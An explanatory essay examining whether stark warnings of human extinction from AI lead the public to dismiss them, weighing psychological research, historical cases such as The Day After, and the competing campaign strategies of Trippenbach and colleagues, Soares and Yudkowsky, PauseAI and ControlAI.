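# Whether stark warnings about AI risk make people dismiss them

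## What the question is and how it can be tested

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies think that advanced AI poses one. In May 2023, hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who share this worry disagree about how plainly to express it. A stark message, which states the worst outcome without softening it, might alarm the public into action, but it might also lead people to dismiss the warning as not credible or not worth attention.

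Suppose a campaigner drafts two versions of a leaflet. In both, she writes that companies are building AI systems they cannot reliably control, and she asks readers to support a law requiring safety tests before release. In one she warns that untested AI could put millions of people out of work, and in the other that it could kill everyone on Earth. A reader of the jobs version might believe it immediately because a friend has just lost a job, and then sign a petition for the law, or instead retrain for a more secure job and forget about the law. A reader of the extinction version might be shaken enough to write to his representative. He might instead decide that the campaigner is a crank and trust her less about the safety tests too. Or he might believe her and do nothing, because nothing he could do seems likely to help.

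There are three competing views on how campaigners should warn people about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people react defensively to talk of extinction, and that campaigners do better with proximate harms, which are the harms from AI that people already see or expect in their own lives. Others hold that describing the full danger persuades people most. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an example of such a stark message. A third view is that the effect depends on whether listeners hear about a remedy they think would work, from a speaker they trust.

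### Motivated reasoning

The worry that stark messages put people off draws on the psychological idea of motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and tends to put in more effort and use the methods she thinks best. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, and searches her memory for facts and rules of thumb that would support it. Kunda's term covers both, but in arguments about AI warnings it means the directional kind: weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants.

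A man choosing between two used cars will compare their service records if he has no favorite. If he already wants the red one, he will remember a cousin who drove that model for fifteen years and decide that the rust is cosmetic, but he probably won't talk himself into a car that does not start. Kunda stressed that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can build a justification that would look reasonable to an outsider, and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. Extinction by AI has no precedent and experts disagree about it, so a listener who would rather not believe in it can justify his doubt much more easily than he could justify doubting a layoff notice.

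One of Kunda's own experiments bears on severity, or how bad a message says an outcome is. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably started with much the same beliefs about caffeine, which suggests that the heavy caffeine users' doubts came from what they stood to lose. The gap among women also appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious, as a critic of stark messages would predict. But the experiment relied on a personal habit that only some readers had. Extinction threatens everybody, so an experimenter cannot find a comparison group with nothing at stake.

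An older objection to this line of research, which Kunda took seriously, is that people may reach comfortable conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believe. A person who has heard several predictions of doom fail can reject the next one for that reason alone, so dismissal by itself is not evidence of motivated reasoning.

### Severity and what changes along with it

Severity is easy to define and hard to isolate. Five other things tend to change when a writer makes a warning more severe: how likely the harm sounds, how near in time it is, how vividly the writer describes it, the emotional tone, and the type of harm. Compare two sentences:

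- "Your boss will probably hand your job to an AI system next year, and you will be the one explaining it to your kids."
- "Advanced AI might eventually lead to human extinction."

The extinction sentence is far more severe, but it is also less definite ("might" instead of "probably"), more distant, more abstract and less emotional in tone, and it concerns death instead of a livelihood. If more people sign a petition after reading the sentence about their boss, severity may have played no part. A cleaner comparison would keep the wording fixed and change only the death toll. It could compare "Within ten years, an AI system that escapes human control could kill a thousand people" with the same sentence ending in "everyone."

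Even that pair does not fully solve the problem, because readers make their own guesses about likelihood. Many will judge the death of everyone less likely than the death of a thousand, though both sentences use the same "could," so researchers have to measure perceived likelihood separately. In the first study of *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. They came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood with impact. In later studies they also asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it occurred.

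It also matters whether "frightening" describes the text or the reader's reaction. Researchers call a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat a fear appeal, and some of them have defined a strong fear appeal as one that arouses a lot of fear. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argued against this kind of definition. If an appeal counts as strong only because it frightens readers, finding that strong appeals persuade doesn't help a writer, because it doesn't show which words produce the fear. He made the same argument about vividness. Under his approach, a researcher defines the message by what it contains (a death toll, a date, a named victim) and measures fear separately, as something that may or may not explain the message's effect.

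Much of the older evidence doesn't separate how severe people think a threat is from how likely they think it is to affect them. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), a synthesis of health research, strong appeals made people see a threat as both more severe and more likely to affect them. Any resulting change in how people responded therefore can't be attributed to severity alone.

### What a message can change

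A message first has to get attention. The listener then judges its credibility, meaning whether the claim and the speaker deserve to be taken seriously. Next comes belief, such as the probability she assigns to extinction, and then concern, which is how much the prospect troubles her. Policy support is whether she favors a particular law or treaty. Action requires her to give something up, such as an hour, a donation, or a vote she would otherwise have cast on other grounds. This order is approximate, since some people sign petitions because a friend asked.

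A gain at one of these steps can come with a loss at another. A headline about the end of the world may attract attention but make its writer less credible; Trippenbach and colleagues expect roughly this from the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Concern also doesn't depend only on how likely people believe a harm to be. A listener might put the chance of a serious AI accident at 20 percent and the chance of extinction at 2 percent, and still worry more about extinction. Nor does concern always lead to political action, even when the harm would affect people directly. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

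Research on other subjects has also found mixed effects. In the 2000 meta-analysis, fear appeals led people to accept the message but also to avoid or resist it defensively. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* studied short videos meant to help viewers spot manipulation. Some viewers became less confident that they could spot it and more willing to share certain manipulative posts, though these side effects were typically small.

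Trade-offs may still be rarer than these cases suggest. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* covers 317 studies and 22 kinds of message variation, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. The claim that stark messages do better at changing attitudes but worse at changing behavior therefore needs evidence. The comparison leaves more room for trade-offs at the earlier steps, attention and credibility. It also concerns only which message does better, so it would hold even if few of the people whose attitudes changed then acted.

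### Three results that people call backfiring

Suppose 50 percent of people who see no message support the safety-testing law. If support is 45 percent among readers of the extinction leaflet, the leaflet has lowered support. If it is 50 percent, the leaflet has had no effect. If it is 55 percent, but 65 percent among readers of the jobs leaflet, the extinction leaflet has worked, though less well than the jobs leaflet. People describe all three results as "backfiring," but they call for different decisions. The campaigner would have done better to stay silent only in the first case. In the third, she should choose the jobs leaflet if she can print only one, and might reasonably print both if she can afford to.

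Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, say a message backfires only if it leaves people worse off than they were before it, or worse off than people who received no message. They studied the correction of false beliefs, where fear of backfiring was once widespread, and concluded that the effect is not robust. In the largest failed replication they describe, researchers corrected 52 claims on politically charged issues, in experiments with more than 10,000 participants, and none of the corrections backfired. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also found backfires in 37 percent of measures that used a single question but only 8 percent of those that combined several, which suggests that noisy measurement is part of the explanation. This evidence applies only partly to warnings about AI, because they are not corrections, but it is still a good reason to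 ask for more than one survey question before believing that a warning backfired.

A small study that finds no difference between groups has not ruled out a moderate effect in either direction. With 100 people in each group and support near 50 percent, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. With 1,000 in each, the figure is about 4 points.

### Three kinds of study

Researchers have tested AI warnings in three main ways. Each uses a different comparison, and that comparison determines which of these results a study can detect.

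| Design | Harm compared with no message | No effect | Less effective than another message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment with a no-message group and several messages | Yes | Yes, if the groups are large | Yes |
| Before-and-after survey of one audience | Only if nothing else moved the answers | Only if nothing else moved the answers | No |
| Forced ranking of messages | No | No | Yes, in respondents' own judgment |

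A survey experiment randomly assigns people to different messages and compares their answers. Hoes and Gilardi ran three, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw five news headlines with short lead texts, either all about AI as an existential threat, all about its immediate harms, or all about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not drive the results. The control group let them test whether a message did more harm than showing no message, as well as how the messages compared with each other.

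Participants in this design have agreed to read whatever the researcher shows them, so it can't measure whether a stark headline attracts attention. Any effect measured minutes after reading may also fade within a week. Swire-Thompson and colleagues recommend a stronger design, in which researchers question every group before and after reading. They also suggest giving the control group a text on the same subject that neither corrects nor confirms the false belief.

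A before-and-after survey compares people with their own earlier answers, which avoids the problem of badly matched groups. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at a Harvard book talk where Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and a longer moderated conversation and audience questions followed. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Because everyone heard the same talk, the survey cannot show whether a milder one would have done better. It also cannot separate the effect of Soares's argument from that of the discussion that followed.

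The audience is a bigger problem for studying dismissal. People who find the idea of AI extinction ridiculous mostly don't attend talks about it. Those who do attend may feel some pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and anonymous polling only partly removes it. Before-and-after surveys are also subject to regression to the mean. Someone who carelessly ticks the lowest answer before a talk will probably tick a higher one afterwards, whatever the speaker said. This effect can look like persuasion if a researcher examines only the initial skeptics, or like a backfire if they examine only the most worried.

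Trippenbach and colleagues ran a forced ranking in which 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four messages drawn at random from a set of 18, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. The set had three messages on each of six themes, including jobs, children and existential risk. This method is good at separating messages that would all be rated favorably on a scale, but the scores are purely relative. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as worst, and doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's views. The ranking would have had a first and a last place even if all 18 messages had raised support for regulation, or all had lowered it. Respondents were also judging what would persuade them, and people can get this wrong. Existential risk came last, which is evidence about which theme to lead with but doesn't show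 whether a stark message works better or worse than no message.

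## The view that stark warnings make people turn away

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction and want laws that would make it less likely, but they don't think campaigners should lead with that risk. They argue that when an issue has low salience, meaning it ranks low among the problems people consider important, lobbyists and officials largely decide policy, and the technology industry lobbies hard. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

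By then, extinction warnings had been in the news for two years. Polls found that around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, but that share was not growing. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data is a rough guide to public concern. Still, they conclude that spreading the extinction message more widely won't be enough, because much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it."

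A mother who reads about Raine can imagine her own son in his place, and she might keep reading to find out how to protect him. If she reads instead that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, she might stop because she has nothing in her life to compare it with and finds the thought unbearable.

Activists who talk to the public about extinction describe similar reactions. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, warns in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief. Accepting the warning means giving up comfortable beliefs, such as that smart people are in charge and that one's children will grow old. People can avoid this by deciding that the scientists are paid by technology companies or belong to a cult. As PauseAI puts it, "it can be easier to dismiss the messenger than to internalize the message."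 People who do accept the warning may feel as powerless as a patient with a terminal diagnosis.

PauseAI asks its members to be patient with people in denial, but it doesn't advise them to stop talking about extinction. If a listener seems unmoved, it suggests making the risk personal by pointing out that his friends and family would die too. PauseAI and Trippenbach and colleagues therefore largely agree about the problem but disagree about how campaigners should respond. To choose between their approaches, a campaigner needs to know why people turn away.

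Some proposed reasons why people dismiss stark warnings involve motivated reasoning, and others involve ordinary limits of understanding. Trippenbach and colleagues group avoidance of death, poor intuition for exponential growth and a lack of personal reference points together as psychological barriers, but only avoidance of death gives the listener a motive to disbelieve. A clearer explanation should help someone who has misunderstood a warning, but someone who doesn't want to believe the warning may just look for flaws in the explanation.

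### Not wanting to believe

According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to cultural values that make their lives feel part of something lasting, so a reminder of death should make them defend those values more strongly. In a typical experiment, some Americans write about their own death and others about watching television. Both groups then rate two essay writers, one who praises the United States and one who criticizes it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favor the pro-American writer more. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people who read about extinction will defend their existing view of the world by minimizing or rejecting the message.

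In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat a classic 1994 version of this experiment at 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants. About half the labs, chosen at random, followed a procedure that the project had refined with advice from several of the original authors. The others worked out their own from the published article. Neither group reproduced the result. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff note in their own account of the project that the timing might explain the failure. The labs collected data in the months around Donald Trump's election in 2016, and at least one original author said they would not have run the study then.

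The study's overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Three defenders of the theory objected that the study's registered plan required at least 40 people in each condition. When they counted only the labs that met this standard, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues tried to settle the dispute in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* by analyzing the data under 45 combinations of rules for which labs and participants to include. Most of the results were evidence against the effect.

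Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed more than 600 studies of death reminders in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias* (2025). They concluded that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. A critic who reanalyzed their data in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) concluded that the published results cannot rule out no effect at all.

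There is better evidence for one part of the theory, that writing about death can put it on people's minds. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. Many of them then completed word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee." Those who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, an average of 0.17 more out of a possible six. The effect was strongest immediately after the writing task, whereas the theory's defenders have argued that people suppress thoughts of death at first. This is evidence against the idea that people automatically shut out such thoughts, but it doesn't show that they will happily keep reading about extinction.

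The theory predicts that people reminded of death will defend their own values. Those values differ, so even if the theory were right, it would not clearly predict that people dismiss AI warnings. A reminder of death might make a believer in technological progress more hostile to the warning, but make a churchgoer who distrusts Silicon Valley more hostile to AI. The theory also fits poorly with Raine's story, which is about death too but is the best example Trippenbach and colleagues give of a story that engaged the public.

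Some people firmly believe in a just world, where people mostly get what they deserve. A catastrophe that kills everyone, infants included, contradicts this belief, and they can protect the belief by doubting the catastrophe. If this is why people dismiss extinction warnings, the warnings should fail mainly with these believers, and should do better when they come with a solution. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported this pattern for climate messages in 2011. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) later revisited their experiments.

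**Solution aversion.** People may also doubt a problem because they dislike its remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this on climate change in *Solution Aversion*. Participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, 55 percent did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief. But Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports the same tendency among liberals. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

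For AI, this predicts that an investor in AI companies will doubt the risk of extinction more when a campaigner asks for a ban on advanced AI than when she asks for safety tests. The starkness of the warning matters only indirectly, because a warning that everyone might die makes a ban sound like the obvious response, even if the campaigner never mentions one.

The experiments that Duke University describes had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the gap between 22 and 55 percent is imprecise. The gap could also reflect distrust rather than motive. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast attached to a carbon tax may trust the forecast less because they suspect that a supporter of the tax picked it.

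When people feel that someone is trying to take away their freedom to choose, they often assert it by resisting. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in 1966. A man who reads "You must call your senator today" on a leaflet may start arguing against it even if he had been planning to call. Experiments on health messages have fairly consistently found that commanding language makes readers angrier and more inclined to argue back, so reactance has firmer support than terror management theory. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor PauseAI mentions reactance by name, but it is a natural explanation for why an alarmed campaigner might put people off.

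A warning can be severe without pressuring the reader. "Untested AI could kill everyone" is as severe as a warning can be, but it doesn't tell the reader to do anything. "You must stop your child from using chatbots" is about a near-term harm, and a parent could easily resent the instruction.

### Not being able to picture it

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people mistake exponential growth for linear growth, and that this makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about AI systems that rapidly speed up AI research, feel unrealistic. If AI systems can do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months, they will be able to do 512-hour tasks after three years. Someone who assumes that the length will grow by one hour every four months will expect only ten-hour tasks. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975 in which people made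 this kind of mistake, including highly educated people who knew about the bias.

The bias is well established, but it explains less than Trippenbach and colleagues need it to. It affects how soon people expect powerful AI, but it would also make them underestimate the speed of job losses. People can also make this mistake only when a warning requires them to extrapolate, and "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" does not.

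People remember information better when they have related it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. In early experiments, people recalled an adjective better if they had been asked whether it described them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nobody has a personal reference point for an AI takeover, because nothing like it has ever happened. They think films such as *The Terminator* provide images of a takeover but make the danger look like fiction.

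The self-reference effect has held up well as a finding about memory. But remembering an adjective is very different from believing a warning, and people remember many claims that they reject. The effect is also no reason to avoid talking about extinction if a campaigner can connect it to the listener's own life, as PauseAI suggests.

Of these explanations, only avoidance of death is a reason to leave extinction out altogether. A campaigner can address the others by dropping the commands, offering a remedy her audience likes, giving dates instead of growth rates, or describing what would happen in the listener's own town. The research supporting the explanation based on avoidance of death is in serious doubt, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their use of terror management theory is "inferential," since nobody had tested it directly on AI warnings.

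### Nuclear war on television

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilized the public, which seems to conflict with the theory that people avoid messages about mass death. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

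This reply helps with the self-reference effect, but not with terror management theory. A film about viewers' own deaths still reminds them that they will die, even if they are familiar with Hiroshima. If viewers could face the film because its subject was concrete, then the problem with AI warnings is that they are abstract, and campaigners could make them concrete while still warning about the same danger.

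The film's audience also had less direct experience than the reply implies. Most Americans in 1983 were born after the war, and no enemy had bombed a city on the US mainland, so the filmmakers had to create much of the personal connection themselves. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* that the ABC executive behind the film wanted to show what would happen to ordinary people rather than the president in his bunker. Someone could make a similar film about AI, but the reply seems right that its viewers would have no real catastrophe like Hiroshima to convince them that the danger was more than fiction.

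Trippenbach and colleagues could have raised another difference, that most Americans already expected a nuclear war before *The Day After* aired. In a late 1981 poll that Overpeck cites, three-quarters expected one within a few years. The film therefore can't show whether a stark message would convince people who doubt the danger.

The film's effect is also unclear. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast that evening. They found that the film neither transformed views on nuclear weapons nor started a new movement against them. The one surprising change was that President Reagan benefited, as presidents often do in a crisis. Overpeck agrees that the film had little effect on support for a freeze on nuclear weapons, which had already reached as high as 80 percent by 1982, but he argues that it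 drew many Americans into the debate.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak's *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) as evidence of the film's success, but the study partly supports both sides. It surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were more pessimistic about their chances of surviving a nuclear war and less confident that they could help prevent one. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, so the surrounding controversy probably contributed. Intentions are weaker evidence than actions, but these viewers do not seem to have turned away. Reagan does not seem to have turned away either. He wrote in his diary that the film "left me greatly depressed" and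 that the country had to do all it could to prevent a nuclear war, as quoted in The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America*.

### The people whom the warnings persuaded

AI safety advocates are another apparent exception to this view, because warnings of extinction often moved them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include themselves in this group, respond that advocates are unusual because they can think about mortality and still function effectively.

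The practical half of this answer is sound. Advocates who ask their colleagues what works will hear from a very skewed sample, because the people who joined the field are the ones who found the warnings convincing. But Trippenbach and colleagues offer no measurements showing that advocates handle thoughts of death any better than other people. They infer it from the warnings having moved advocates without mobilizing the public, which is what they are trying to explain. Advocates may instead have spent longer on the arguments, heard them from people they trusted, or known of a job in which they could help.

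Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns of its dangers, explains in an interview quoted by PauseAI why he took so long to worry: "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it." He is describing motivated reasoning, but his resistance gave way with time and argument, so it was not an inborn inability to face the danger. The polls that found around 60 percent of people concerned about losing control of AI are also hard to square with the idea that much of the public can't engage with the danger. Those people may be doing nothing about it, but failing to act is a different problem from being unable to engage.

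### Leading with harms people already see

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners begin with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test. They suggest first approaching two groups that are already worried about AI and unusually likely to take civic action. One is mostly educated office workers who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs. The other is older and more affluent, and worries more about society than about its own work.

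The next step is to turn these worries into demand for laws that also cover catastrophic risks. Public anger about a teenager's suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a lasting environmental agenda.

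This strategy does not depend on terror management theory. Even if people can think about extinction, more of them may be willing to campaign to protect their children, and a law that they win could still make extinction less likely. The weak point is that a law prompted by one harm may not address the other. A safety test written in response to a suicide would probably check how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager. Lawmakers would add a check for whether an AI system can evade human control only if someone persuaded them to, and that person would have to explain why it matters. Trippenbach and colleagues recognize that campaigns may stall at measures such as age limits for chatbots. They want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation, and to keep pushing after the first law passes.

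## The view that the danger should be stated in full

Soares and Yudkowsky think that most people have never heard the case that AI threatens human survival from someone who plainly believes it, and that those who do hear it often take it seriously. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), works on the same assumption. Its staff tell lawmakers about the risk of extinction "without mincing words," as ControlAI's Andrea Miotti (2026) puts it, and more than 110 British lawmakers have backed its campaign.

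In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares asks people to say plainly what they think the real problem is. This concerns the content of a warning, not its tone, so a speaker can still politely tell a senator that he is free to disagree. In the discussion below the post, Soares approves of "I'm not talking about a tiny risk." He objects when someone who fears superintelligence says only that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.

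A speaker can follow this advice without sharing Soares's confidence. One commenter rejected the claim in the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book but agreed that people should state their firm beliefs without embarrassment. The commenter firmly believed that existential risk from AI is real and that society is doing too little about it.

### A remedy as drastic as a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, wants governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI everywhere. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky describes a draft treaty under which all the specialized chips used for large AI systems would be kept in a limited number of internationally supervised data centers. Companies would lose fortunes, and governments would give up a technology they expect to make them richer and stronger. A government worried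 about unemployment might pay for retraining, but it would hardly agree to such a treaty. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* therefore concludes that "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action that is required."

MIRI also worries that lawmakers who see AI as one issue among many will trade away the strongest parts of a bill, since legislatures work by compromise. It expects them to insist on those parts only if they understand that AI could kill their own children.

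A campaign probably couldn't win such a treaty without mentioning extinction. But people might still reject the full message, perhaps out of solution aversion, since few remedies are as drastic as this treaty. A campaigner who wants only a law requiring safety tests before release has less need of the full message, because much smaller harms would justify that law.

### Laws that fit only the smaller harm

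A law against deepfakes does not stop a company from building superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares accepts that campaigns on different AI harms can sometimes help each other, but he thinks the world is extremely unlikely to stumble into an adequate response to superintelligence while discussing something else. ControlAI refuses to support even a moratorium on AI data centers, because it wants a policy that would stop everyone, including foreign governments, from building superintelligence.

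Trippenbach and colleagues answer that campaigners should keep working to broaden the first law after it passes. Soares replies that there may not be time. A campaign that needs two years to win a child-safety law and two more to extend it to catastrophic risks will finish too late if superintelligence arrives in three.

In the comments on Soares's post, someone who spent about a year at PauseAI's global organization described trying the gradual approach. PauseAI hoped that people who joined for other reasons would later come to care about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organizers of the Facebook group "Artists Against Generative AI," which had 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in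 everything PauseAI does. For example, when PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, its signs and speeches gave extinction as a major reason to care.

This is one person's account of one group, and copyright isn't a theme that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. Parents might have responded better than artists did. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence "can only rally so many people," and that anger at AI companies and everyday worries such as job loss are much more widespread.

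### Hedging can sound like disbelief

Soares remarks that a passenger who sees their car hurtling toward a cliff shouts "stop" and doesn't propose a talk about gravity risks. He thinks that when a warning doesn't match the size of the danger, listeners notice and suspect that the speaker doesn't really believe it or wants something else. He thinks they also notice embarrassment, and are more likely to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker does.

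Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He describes the final bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports, and asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose that. Afterwards, Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance warned that it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry.

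A friend of Soares who had helped write SB 1047 thought instead that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares admits that the evidence fits both explanations. A critic, called Buck by other commenters, asked who would have switched sides to support a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors lobbying against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that, as far as he remembers, he had expected the stronger version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. The bill's failure therefore isn't evidence that plain speaking wins votes in the short run.

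Buck also thought speakers should not treat a contested claim as obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares agreed that speakers should keep in mind what their listeners believe. He objected to people who are so caught up in whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent that they forget to say that both are reasons to stop. But some hedging accurately reports what the speaker thinks. A commenter whose estimate was closer to 25 percent replied that they could not honestly say the risk was a reason to stop without more detail, because a badly designed halt might make things worse.

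### Waiting for someone else to speak

Three senators might each worry about extinction but say nothing because each assumes that the other two would laugh. Each then takes the others' silence as confirmation. If one of them gives a speech about it, the other two learn that they are not alone, even if they learn nothing new about AI. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Miotti says ControlAI is trying to create common knowledge, "so people know that other people know about this risk."

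Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians learn to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping everyone out, which he thought could start within three years. Soares also reports that some members of Congress praised his book privately, but as of June 2025 none would endorse it publicly.

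AI safety researchers can keep each other quiet in the same way. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, both now with ControlAI, complain that many researchers privately think AI progress should stop but publicly support letting it continue with safeguards. As a result, the two were often told that their view was a minority one, even among people worried about AI.

By September 2026, more politicians were speaking in stark terms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Murphy accusing AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first." Cruz, who had earlier called regulation a roadblock, now described the risks as "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. This is consistent with the idea that each public warning makes the next one easier. But AI had also become much more capable, and Buck had already attributed almost all of the earlier change in Washington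 to AI's growing capabilities.

Plain speaking helps in this way only if many people are already worried. If most senators privately find the idea absurd, a speech about extinction may show them that their colleagues do too. The number of people who speak may also matter more than how starkly they speak. Still, a vague statement of concern about "AI risks" would do less to show worried senators that others share their fear, because they could think it was about chatbots giving bad advice.

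### Is it honest to lead with jobs?

If the campaigner with two leaflets fears extinction most but hands out the one about jobs, Leahy and Alfour would probably say she is lying. They count it as lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, whatever the intention.

In the top comment on their post, a reader objects that this isn't what people mean by a lie, although hiding a belief can be misleading. The commenter also argues that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't pretend elsewhere not to want $20.

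By this standard, the jobs leaflet is honest if the campaigner believes what it says and would tell anyone who asked that extinction worries her more. Everyone who argues in public chooses which of their real concerns to raise. She would be deceiving people if she wrote that jobs were her main reason, or exaggerated a harm she thought was minor.

ControlAI has been accused of exaggerating in its campaign against deepfakes, which it ran before it focused on extinction risk. In the comments on Alfour's *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), a critic addressed as Habryka called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading.

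People may feel misled even when nobody has lied to them. A man who signs a petition for a safer crosswalk might be annoyed to learn that the organizer mainly wanted to keep trucks off her own street, even if the crosswalk is as dangerous as she said. Andrew Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) expresses a similar annoyance at organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, deeply disagrees with people who fear extinction from AI but respects their honesty.

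Ng's reaction shows that opponents will look for a campaign's motives and publicize them, though it doesn't show how a worried parent would feel, because he already opposed slowing AI down. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their strategy, so campaigners who follow it should assume their audience will find out. The campaigner could protect herself by adding a sentence to the jobs leaflet saying that she also fears something worse. Soares would probably still object to the order, but even he suggests telling a senator who disagrees about extinction that they can cooperate where their interests overlap.

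### The people they don't hear from

Advocates hear from the people they persuade, but those who think they are cranks mostly stop replying. Soares at least reports how many people he asked to endorse the book. Most of the elected officials and AI workers declined to comment, and celebrities he emailed without an introduction seldom replied. Of seven national security professionals, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who doubted that AI would lead to extinction but did not dismiss the warning, and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

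In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's García Martínez warns that British parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing stupid. She therefore judges whether they agree by what they do afterwards, such as publicly supporting the campaign or introducing her to a colleague. She had been told that lawmakers would never sign a statement with such strong wording, but some did.

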